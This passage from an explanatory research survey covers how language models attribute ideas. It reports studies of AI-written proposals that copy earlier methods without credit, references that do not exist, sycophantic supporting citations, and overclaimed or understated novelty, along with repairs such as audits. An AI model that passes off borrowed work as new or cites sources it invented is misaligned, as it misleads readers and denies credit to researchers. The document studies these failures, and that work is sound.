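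Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to assume plagiarism and look for the source. The experts scored each document from 1, for a completely original proposal, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A score of 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works. For every score of 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score to reflect their replies.

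After this check, 12 of the 50 documents (24%) still scored 4 or 5, and none of them acknowledged the source. The share rises to 36% if cases where the source's authors could not be reached are included. Five of the 12 confirmed cases were among the published examples. One proposed a "resonance graph" that corresponded to the "weighted adjacency matrix" in an existing paper, and the rest of its method matched that paper too. Expert reviewers in an earlier study had not noticed the match, but they were scoring novelty rather than looking for a source.

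Looking for plagiarism may have made the experts too ready to find it. In four cases the source's authors lowered the score by two points or more. The confirmed cases are more reliable, though an author may also be quick to recognise their own method in someone else's. Gupta and Pruthi did not have the experts examine human-written proposals in the same way, so the 24% isn't evidence that models copy more than people do.

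Lost provenance can't explain all of this copying either. The system that wrote the new proposals began by retrieving papers on the topic, so it may have had some of the sources in its context.

### How well automatic checks find the source

The system also had its own plagiarism check. It searched Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, and had a model compare each proposal with the ten most similar results. This check removed only about 1% of proposals, and every document the experts scored 5 had passed a check of this kind.

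To find out why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the methods of 480 existing papers as new proposals. They then tested whether models could detect the copying under three conditions:

| What the model had | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| The proposal and a Semantic Scholar search | 68.5% | 51.3% |
| The proposal and its own memory | 32.7% | 1.3% |

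The models usually recognised the copying when they had both texts, so their main difficulty was finding the source. Assuming they judged a source equally well whether they found it or were given it, GPT-4o found the right paper about 77% of the time and Claude about 58%. GPT-4o may have done better from memory because it had written the disguised versions. Some of the papers may also have been missing from Claude's training data.

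Two other tools did worse. The researchers tested Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, and OpenScholar, a system that searches 45 million papers, on 36 of the disguised proposals each, and neither detected any.

Every proposal in this test was a copy, so a program that called everything plagiarised would have scored 100%. The figures don't show how often the checks would wrongly flag an original proposal. The models are also old, and newer ones probably search better. But the comparison between memory and search used the same model on the same task, and search raised Claude's success rate from almost zero to about half.

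### References that do not exist

A model asked to support a claim can produce something that looks like a reference even when it has no source to recall. It was trained on a vast number of titles, surnames and years, and can combine them plausibly the same way it continues any other text.

In *RESEARCHMATH-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) measured how often models cite sources that don't exist when working on mathematics. They gave eight open models 90 research-level problems each, with no internet access. A program extracted everything in the models' reasoning that looked like a reference, and an AI agent searched the web to check whether each source existed. The agent judged 3,492 of the 19,864 mentions (17.6%) to be fake. More than half of the 720 responses contained at least one of these.

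The eight models formed four pairs, each with an older and a newer model from the same family:

| Older and newer model | Mentions per response | Fakes per response | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, V4-Pro | 4.9, then 57.8 | 0.5, then 11.6 | 10.2%, then 20.1% |
| Kimi K2, K2.6 | 1.9, then 60.0 | 0.1, then 8.3 | 5.3%, then 13.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5, then 36.7 | 1.4, then 7.7 | 21.5%, then 21.0% |
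| Qwen3 235B, Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3, then 32.7 | 4.5, then 4.8 | 22.2%, then 14.7% |

The newer models mentioned far more sources, and in every pair the newer model produced more fake ones per response. But the share of mentions that were fake rose clearly in only two pairs and fell in one, so the newer models did not all become less accurate.

Son and colleagues suggest that the newer models learned to cite while training with search tools and kept up the habit when the tools were missing, but they didn't test this explanation. They found that telling one model to attempt the problem and state which steps remained unresolved reduced the share of responses with fabricated citations from 38% to 7%. This suggests the model didn't have to invent references, though it may have done so less often only because it stopped surveying the literature.

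The 17.6% figure comes from working notes, where a model may mention a half-remembered title and never use it. The agent may also have missed some obscure but real papers. But it checked only whether each source existed, so it counted real papers as genuine even if they were irrelevant to the claim.

That kind of error also occurs in finished proofs. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several agents plan, write and check proofs. It reports that without a dedicated citation check, a "high percentage" of the citations from strong models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were faulty. Some models credited a theorem to the wrong source, and others cited a real paper for a statement it did not contain.

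QED therefore requires the exact statement of each cited result and has another agent compare it with the source. The complete system solved five of 18 research projects that experts had proposed, and the experts confirmed that those results were new. But this comparison can only catch bad citations, so a proof that used Cohn and Miller's step without citing anything for it would pass.

### Which papers models choose to cite

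Even when models cite real papers, they tend to choose different ones from human authors. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid the sentences containing citations, about 64,000 of them, in 1,746 conference papers on language processing. For each hidden sentence, a model saw the sentences before and after it, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works cited. The model then wrote a replacement and chose that many real works to cite.

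The researchers matched 86.7% of the human authors' references to a publication database. For the six models, the rate ranged from 39.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 81.9% for DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers used the same matching procedure for both, so the difference suggests that the models invented or garbled far more references than people did. The mathematics study has no such human comparison, although the human authors here had bibliographies to work from and the models wrote from memory.

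The models also tended to cite famous papers. The works DeepSeek cited in support of claims had about 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose, and the works GPT-5.1 cited had about 3.6 times as many. This could give credit to the wrong person, because a famous paper may have popularised an idea from a lesser-known one. Radu and Rocher (2026), in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, worry that it will further erase researchers who already get too little credit. They argue that anyone who uses text from a model must remain responsible for finding the original author.

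Liu and colleagues found that people cited a work to disagree with it or improve on it in 19% of cases, compared with 10.7% to 17.2% for the models. When a person had cited a work this way, the models cited it as support instead 12.5% to 31.1% of the time.

Missing context may explain part of this, since a model that sees two neighbouring sentences can't always tell that the author disagrees with someone. But if uncertainty were the only cause, the models should have defaulted to neutral mentions, the most common kind. Instead, five of the six wrote too many supporting citations. Liu and colleagues suggest a link with sycophancy. Giving GPT-5.1 web search barely changed how critical its citations were, so being able to find papers doesn't by itself make a model describe them as a human author would.

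### Training a model to remember its sources

Since ordinary training doesn't connect ideas to documents, some researchers have tried to add the connection. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) inserted an identifier into the text of each training document. They then trained the model on questions whose answers ended with the identifier of the right document. They tested it with questions about documents that had appeared in the first stage of training but not in the question-and-answer stage.

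The documents were short biographies of invented people, with facts such as where a person had studied. The models achieved what Khalifa and colleagues call reasonable attribution, but placing the identifier once at the end of each document was not enough. The models learned to produce it after the whole document and could not reliably connect it to a single fact. Showing them the same facts in different orders helped.

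Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, used real documents from Wikipedia, the web and scientific papers, with titles as identifiers. They found that simply adding the title to the end of each document had a similar weakness. The models could attach a title to a passage they had memorised word for word, but often failed when an answer paraphrased the passage or combined several facts.

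Their remedy was to generate a large amount of extra training text of two kinds:

1. Questions that name a document and ask about its contents, which teach the model to go from source to fact.
2. Answers that draw on several related documents and cite each one, which teach it to go from fact to source.

On two small Qwen models, this improved citation precision (the share of citations that were correct) on every task, by up to 30.2 percentage points over the simple method. Precision was still rising when the extra text reached 16 times the size of the original documents. The software let the models choose only from titles in the collection, so they could not invent a title, though they could still choose the wrong one.

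These results suggest that a language model can learn where its knowledge came from. The bigger obstacle is that developers don't usually train for it. Doing so for an entire training collection would be expensive if it needed several times as much text. The experiments also didn't test ideas as abstract as a step in a proof. Learning the source of a proof step would probably be harder, because a mathematician who reuses one usually changes the notation and applies it to a different function.

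### Tracing an output back to the training text

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and looks for the sources of its output afterwards. Influence functions estimate how much an output would have changed if a given training document had counted for more or less. Khalifa and colleagues mention attempts to scale these methods to large models. A simpler method is to search the training text for passages that resemble the output.

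Outsiders can rarely do either, because most leading developers keep their training data private. Mossel names IBM's Granite models as an exception. Even with access, a search for similar wording could miss an idea that the model had rephrased or learned from text in another language. Turnitin caught none of the disguised proposals, which suggests this problem is serious, although Turnitin searches its own collection and not a model's training data.

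Such methods can also credit the wrong source, because the document that influenced a model most may be a textbook or a set of lecture notes that explains somebody else's theorem. Huang and colleagues' training has a similar limit, since on their longer tasks a citation counts as correct if the document supports the statement, whoever published the idea first. Even a perfect record of what a model had read would not cover ideas it rediscovered, which need credit too.

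### Searching the literature after writing

A literature search can find earlier work whether the model borrowed the idea or rediscovered it, and it doesn't require access to the training data. Models can do such searches well. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that their searches with GPT-5 found published solutions to ten supposedly open Erdős problems and notable partial progress on ten others.

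A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence. Mossel describes how a model may truthfully tell a user that it couldn't find a result anywhere, and the user then announces the result as new. A search could easily have missed the 1981 remark that answered an Erdős problem. A careful author would search for the idea under several names and ask a specialist, as Feng and colleagues did.

Finding a source also doesn't guarantee that a system will credit it properly. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier audit of commercial search engines that write answers, in which the citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. How a product credits its sources depends partly on its design. Some systems retrieve pages first and write from them, but the model may still rely on what it learned in training and cite a page it hardly used. Others write first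 and then look for supporting pages, so the cited page may have had no part in producing the answer.

Keeping better records helps only if the system uses them correctly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims in papers by AI research agents against the files the agents had saved. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in those files but came from a different experiment, measurement or run than the paper stated. These errors concerned the agents' own results and did not involve lost training data. Checking only whether a number appeared somewhere in the files would have missed at least 87% of the misattributions.

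Forgetting where an idea came from can therefore explain why a model writing from memory would leave out Cohn and Miller, or not notice that their step was borrowed. But it doesn't explain why nobody looked the step up, since a search like Miller's doesn't require remembering the paper.

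## Whether supplying the context fixes the failure

Suppose someone had run Miller's search and put the 2016 paper by Cohn and Miller into the model's context window. If missing context was the whole problem, the model would have credited them. But it could have read the paper, perhaps even cited it, and still presented the borrowed step as new.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (*RINI*, September 2026) ran the most direct test so far of whether missing capability or missing context is the more likely cause, using machine-learning research proposals instead of proofs.

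### Writing with the earlier paper at hand

Each case paired a research problem and a method with two earlier papers, a prior that had already established the method's central idea and a control on the same topic that had not. A model then wrote a short proposal using a set of sources that included an excerpt from one of the two. The instructions, the other sources and the length of the excerpt were the same in both conditions. The instructions asked for the expected contribution relative to the supplied literature, so the model had been told to compare its idea with those papers.

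The writers in the last of three rounds were three Chinese models, Qwen3.7-max, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, with extended reasoning switched off. The rounds covered 71 different cases in total.

Du and colleagues measured "unsupported novelty". A judge model rated each of a proposal's main claims twice on a scale from 0 (repeats known work) to 4 (first, best or unique). The first rating, ℓ, is how much novelty the claim asserts. The second, ℓ*, is how much it could honestly assert given the prior. The proposal's score adds up the excess over all its claims:

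Gap = Σ max(ℓ − ℓ*, 0).

For example, a proposal might call its method the first of its kind (4) when the prior supports only a minor contribution (1), and slightly oversell an application (2 instead of 1). Its score would be (4 − 1) + (2 − 1) = 4.

The average score with the control paper minus the average score with the prior was −0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.51 to 0.15), where a positive difference would have meant that the prior helped. Even the top of the interval would mean a drop of only one level on one claim in about every seventh proposal, so any benefit was tiny by this measure.

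The measure is crude, though, because a model that drops one exaggerated claim and adds another gets the same total. Human annotators also judged whether each proposal written with the prior claimed less credit for the central idea than its paired control. Their judgments matched the direction of the score in only 91 of 175 pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

### Recognising a paper without crediting it

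The annotators' own findings are more informative. They cover the 175 readable proposals from the third round that models wrote with the prior at hand:

| What the proposal did | Number |
|---|---|
| Recognised that the prior bore on its central idea | 137 of 175 |
| Correctly credited the prior with that idea | 61 of 175 |
| Claimed less for itself than its control partner did | 69 of 175 |
| Claimed a more specific novelty instead | 71 of 175 |
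| Claimed a specific novelty that the prior also contained | 37 of those 71 |

At least 76 proposals therefore recognised that the paper was relevant and still didn't credit it properly. A missing paper can't explain those failures.

Some of these failures may come from factual errors about the prior work rather than from disregard for credit norms. In 96 of the 170 proposals where annotators could decide, the model misdescribed the prior paper's method, findings or scope. If the model's account of a paper wrongly omits a mechanism, the model will claim that mechanism as new even when it is following credit norms.

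Some of the models also had less context than the table suggests. They saw at most 180 words of the prior, while the annotators could consult the whole paper when checking the more specific claims. For some of those 37 proposals, the passage that ruled out the claim may not have been in the context window.

### Three ways to repair a proposal

Du and colleagues then had GPT-6 Sol, a stronger model from OpenAI, revise all 360 proposals from the third round in three ways, at low reasoning effort:

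1. For self-revision, the model received the proposal and a description of its central idea, but no earlier paper.
2. For retrieve-and-revise, it also received the excerpt from the prior and a statement that the prior establishes the idea. It then rewrote the whole proposal.
3. For the audit, which the researchers call RINI, it received the same excerpt and statement but worked in two stages. It first quoted up to five claims from the proposal and recorded whether the proposal presented each as its own, whether the prior covered it, and which passage proved this. It also noted any difference that would remain. Then it replaced at most four passages.

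In one case, a proposal introduced a search method that compares every word of a query with every word of a document and adds up the best matches. An existing system called ColBERT already works this way. The audit matched the claim to the passage about ColBERT, and the model changed the text to say that the proposal adopts ColBERT's method. The model also rewrote promises of better results as questions to test in the experiment. The research plan stayed the same.

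Five people judged the revisions without knowing which method had produced them. A revision counted as successful if it fixed the claim, added no new error of this kind and kept the useful research content. On the 240 proposals that needed fixing, self-revision succeeded 11.7% of the time, retrieve-and-revise 39.1% and the audit 72.2%.

It is tempting to read these figures as a division of causes, with about 27 points for context, 33 for procedure and the remaining 28 for missing ability. Splitting the proposals by how the models first wrote them shows why that doesn't work:

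| Successful repairs | Self-revision | Retrieve-and-revise | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 178 proposals written without the prior | 1 (0.6%) | 68 (38%) | 126 (71%) |
| 62 proposals written with the prior | 30 (48%) | 26 (42%) | 46 (74%) |

(The overall rates give each research problem equal weight, so they differ slightly from what these counts would give.)

The 11.7% averages two very different situations. Supplying the prior paper made a large difference when the first model had never seen it. If that model had already seen it, a second look at the proposal fixed almost half the cases, and supplying the paper again didn't help. Those proposals probably already mentioned the paper, so GPT-6 Sol could work from that mention. "Self-revision" is a misleading name, since a stronger model was correcting the work of three others.

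Retrieve-and-revise adds both the paper excerpt and the conclusion to draw from it to self-revision. No version gave GPT-6 Sol the excerpt alone and left the model to work out why it mattered.

Besides a procedure, the audit adds an instruction in its second prompt to withdraw or narrow claims that the prior covers and to attribute the idea to the prior. The retrieve-and-revise prompt doesn't include this instruction explicitly. It states that the prior establishes the idea and that the model must not call any remaining difference novel without support. A model could easily respond by deleting the word "novel" and crediting nobody, which the annotators did not accept as a repair. Across all 360 proposals, retrieve-and-revise left 158 partly repaired and only eight with no repair. Adding one sentence about giving credit might have closed much of the gap, but the researchers didn't test this.

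Editing a few passages is also safer than rewriting everything. The full rewrites introduced new errors about who contributed what in 29 proposals, and the audit introduced none. But in 67 cases a program rejected the audit's edits and restored the original text, for instance because the edits replaced too much. All 44 of the audit's outright failures were among these cases, so its failure rate doesn't measure what the model couldn't do.

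The audit's advantage may also be smaller than it looks. In a later check, reviewers who saw only the final versions of 30 proposals found that 24 of the audited versions needed no further correction, compared with 19 of the direct rewrites. That gap of 17 percentage points is about half the gap in the original judgements, though 30 proposals is a small sample.

### How much the paper helped

The repair data also suggest that the prior initially helped more than the novelty score implies. Annotators saw each proposal three times, once with each revision. They found that 178 of the 180 proposals written with the control paper needed correction all three times, compared with 62 of the 180 written with the prior.

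The annotators were inconsistent about this second group. They faulted roughly 160 of the 180 when the proposals appeared next to a full rewrite, but only about 75 when they appeared next to an audited version. So the size of the benefit is uncertain. But without the paper, the models almost never gave the right credit, even though their training data probably included some of these well-known methods. We would expect this if models reuse ideas without being able to recall their sources.

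The study therefore gives some support to both explanations. Models almost always needed the paper to give proper credit, but they often failed to do so even when they had it. GPT-6 Sol repaired most of the proposals once it had clear instructions and a procedure, so at least one current model can do this kind of correction.

### When the model's judgement doesn't reach the answer

The proposals claimed too much credit. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) found that newer models make the opposite mistake and credit earlier papers with work those papers hadn't done.

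Zyskind took 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at a conference on language models. The papers had appeared after the models' training, and the models' searches excluded them, so the questions should have looked open. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged that 98% of the questions had not been studied. When it answered normally, it said so plainly only 8% of the time. Usually it acknowledged that the question was open but described related work as having already done most of it. All six leading systems had such a gap, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points. In a comparison of 22 models that received the same papers, the more capable ones tended to have larger gaps.

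When the models had a paper that answered the question, they said so in 88% to 100% of ordinary answers.

More relevant context even made the answers worse. On a separate set of open questions, the models hedged in 61% of answers when given the closest related paper, but in only 33% when Zyskind replaced it with one that only shared the topic. Their separate yes-or-no judgements hardly got worse after the replacement.

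The models could also catch most of their own exaggerations. In one part of the study, three models made 138 wrong claims that a paper nearly answered a question. When they checked the papers separately, they rejected 120 of those claims.

Zyskind's remedy was to have a program assemble a new answer from the model's own judgement and its own checks of the papers. This raised Astra's rate of plain answers from 8% to 95%. Across the six systems, 92% of the assembled answers were plain. Instructing the systems to state the judgement first raised the rate only from 52% to 63%, because the paragraphs that followed still made the question sound partly answered. AI models classified all these answers, so the figures depend on what those models counted as plain.

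The assembled answers contained no facts the model lacked, so missing context can't explain the original failure. In both studies, models didn't use in their writing what they could work out about a paper. The wording of the request may explain why the errors run in opposite directions. A request for a proposal invites the writer to announce a contribution, while the question "Has this already been studied?" invites a search for overlap.

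### Records of everyday life

*CL-bench Life* (Dou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond crediting papers and tests how well models use everyday material such as group chats, personal notes and bank statements. Each of its 405 tasks comes with text that contains everything a model needs. GPT-5.4, the best of ten models, solved 19.3% of the tasks with that text and 1.7% when given only the user's final question.

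The fall to 1.7% is partly a result of the task design, since a task like adding up a bank statement is impossible without the statement. More importantly, GPT-5.4 failed four-fifths of the tasks even when it had all the material. It used the material incorrectly in 79.7% of these failures and left out something relevant in 36.0%; a failure could count as both. GPT-5.4 did best on the longest texts, so length wasn't the main obstacle.

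Each task has about 13 requirements, and a model that misses one fails the whole task. A model that met each requirement 88% of the time, independently of the others, would solve 0.88^13, or about 19%, of the tasks. If meeting 60% of the requirements were enough to pass, GPT-5.4 would pass about 77% of the tasks.

Group conversations come closest to etiquette, and the models' most common mistake in them was confusing people's roles. In one task, Alice, Brenda and Clara answer questions from the public in a chat channel. The conversation shows that Clara makes the final decisions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro took Alice to be in charge because she had created the channel and set out its working rules. An assistant that made this mistake might bypass Clara without realising it.

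In *Ask Before You Answer*, Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on four newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Kimi K3. These models met 81% of the requirements whose wording mostly appeared in the final request, but only 67% of the others. In one conversation, a user pasted in fifty chess games and mentioned not being comfortable with chess notation. Two messages later, the user asked which moves would have been better, and all four models answered in chess notation even though they had been given the relevant context.

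In Qi and colleagues' remedy, the model turns the request into a list of requirements and questions, looks for the answers in the conversation, and checks its reply against them. This raised the share of tasks solved from 14.6% to 21.0%. With GPT-6 Luna, most of the gain came from fixed instructions, such as to read every relevant part and include every qualifying item. The questions written for each request added less, and checking the reply added very little.

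Telling models to reason step by step has had mixed results. In *LongSocialBench* (2026), which gives models complete online discussion threads, this prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score from 60.0 to 66.7 but lowered the score of GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker model, from 42.0 to 39.9.

An earlier benchmark, CL-bench, shows a similar pattern with professional material. *ContextGuard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the benchmark's tasks with the material and 0.9% of a sample without it. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or its material, so the models had nearly all the information they needed. Twelve existing methods for using that material better brought only limited gains.

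### Telling the model the norms

In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) gave models the norms themselves. In their test, SNIC, someone asks for an object using a description that fits several. For example, Jordan is cooking and asks Taylor for "the mug" when one mug is clean and two are dirty. People cook with clean things, so Jordan presumably means the clean mug. If Jordan were washing up, "the mug" would mean a dirty one.

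The researchers started with 51 scenes for which they had people's answers. A program varied the objects and settings to produce 9,000 items, which cover seven norms and two conflicts between norms. Twelve models answered first from a plain description of the scene, then with an added formal description that numbered every object, and then with a list of the norms as well.

| Model | Plain description | With formal description | With norms listed too |
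|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6% | 51.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 44.8% | 45.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3 3B | 33.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% |
| Average of all 12 | 44.2% | 44.1% | 70.5% |

Giving models more detail about the scene made no difference on average, but telling them the norms made a large difference. Abrams and colleagues take this as a sign that models don't know such norms well but can follow them when told what they are.

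That may be right for the smallest models. But GPT-4.1 had almost certainly learned that people cook with clean utensils, and it probably just didn't use that norm to interpret an ambiguous request until it was given the list. The list also showed what kind of answer the researchers wanted, but it contained every norm in the test, so the models still had to work out which one applied. GPT-4.1 almost always did. Llama-3 3B did worse with the formal description and the norms than with the plain description alone, so extra instructions are of little use to a model too weak to follow them.

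All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a newer one might well need no list.

### Missing ability or missing instruction

When a model succeeds only after someone gives it a procedure, the procedure may have supplied a missing skill, as the capability view holds, or it may have prompted the model to use a skill it already had. To tell which, we have to look at what each procedure contains.

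In Zyskind's experiment, the model made every judgement and the program only arranged the results. The template isn't specific to any field, so a developer would only need to build it into a product once. This is a good argument that the failure comes from missing instructions, or at least from poor product design.

In the audit of research proposals, by contrast, the researchers had already found the prior work, picked out the idea at issue and told the model that the prior work established it. A competent author has to do all of this alone. Gupta and Pruthi had found that locating the source was the main difficulty for the models they tested. The success rate of 72.2% therefore describes what a model can do after someone else has found the source and linked it to the idea.

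Qi and colleagues' procedure leaves that work to the model, which must find the relevant earlier remark and come up with the right questions itself. The gain was about six percentage points, far less than in the other two experiments. The scoring was much stricter, so the gains aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference fits the idea that models are better at answering a well-chosen question about a norm or a source than at realising that they should ask it. Goel and Gurevych's privacy tests are also consistent with this, since agents leaked much less when they first had to name the recipient and the relevant norms.

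Whether supplying the context fixes the failure also depends on what counts as the agent. Hadfield and her co-authors define normative competence by how well an agent does in a community, whatever goes on inside it. By that definition, a bare model that needs someone to run an audit falls short, but a product whose harness runs the audit automatically could qualify with the same model inside.

Researchers could test whether context is enough by writing one general procedure, such as listing everything a text claims as its author's own and checking who came up with it first. They would then apply it to fields and customs its designers had never considered. If the procedure works there, the models were mainly missing an instruction. If each new community needs its own procedure, the models still can't work out what a community expects.

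### Whether people would do better

Nobody has given human authors the task from the proposal study. They would see at most 180 words of the earlier paper, with no way to look up the rest, and would have to write a short proposal that states its own contribution. A specialist would often know the paper already, but that knowledge is extra context. Some people would oversell their idea too, because proposals reward it.

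A fair comparison would give graduate students the same excerpts and limits, mix their proposals with the models', and have the same annotators judge all of the proposals. The students could then revise their proposals with and without the audit. If the audit improved the students' proposals as much as the model's, needing an audit would not be evidence of a defect specific to models.

*CL-bench Life* has no human score either. Experts spent about 13 hours preparing each set of material and its tasks. Preparation time isn't solving time, but someone with only ten minutes would probably miss some of the 13 requirements too.

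Only Abrams and colleagues collected answers from people (210 of them). The researchers kept only the scenes in which the object favoured by the norm received the most votes or tied for the most. Even in those scenes, only about half of the responses picked that object alone, ranging from 31% to 65% depending on the norm. About a third picked it along with other objects.

Without the list of norms, the models scored between 39% and 69% on the same 51 scenes. People could tick several objects, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the models', but the models didn't appear to be worse than a typical participant at guessing which mug someone meant.
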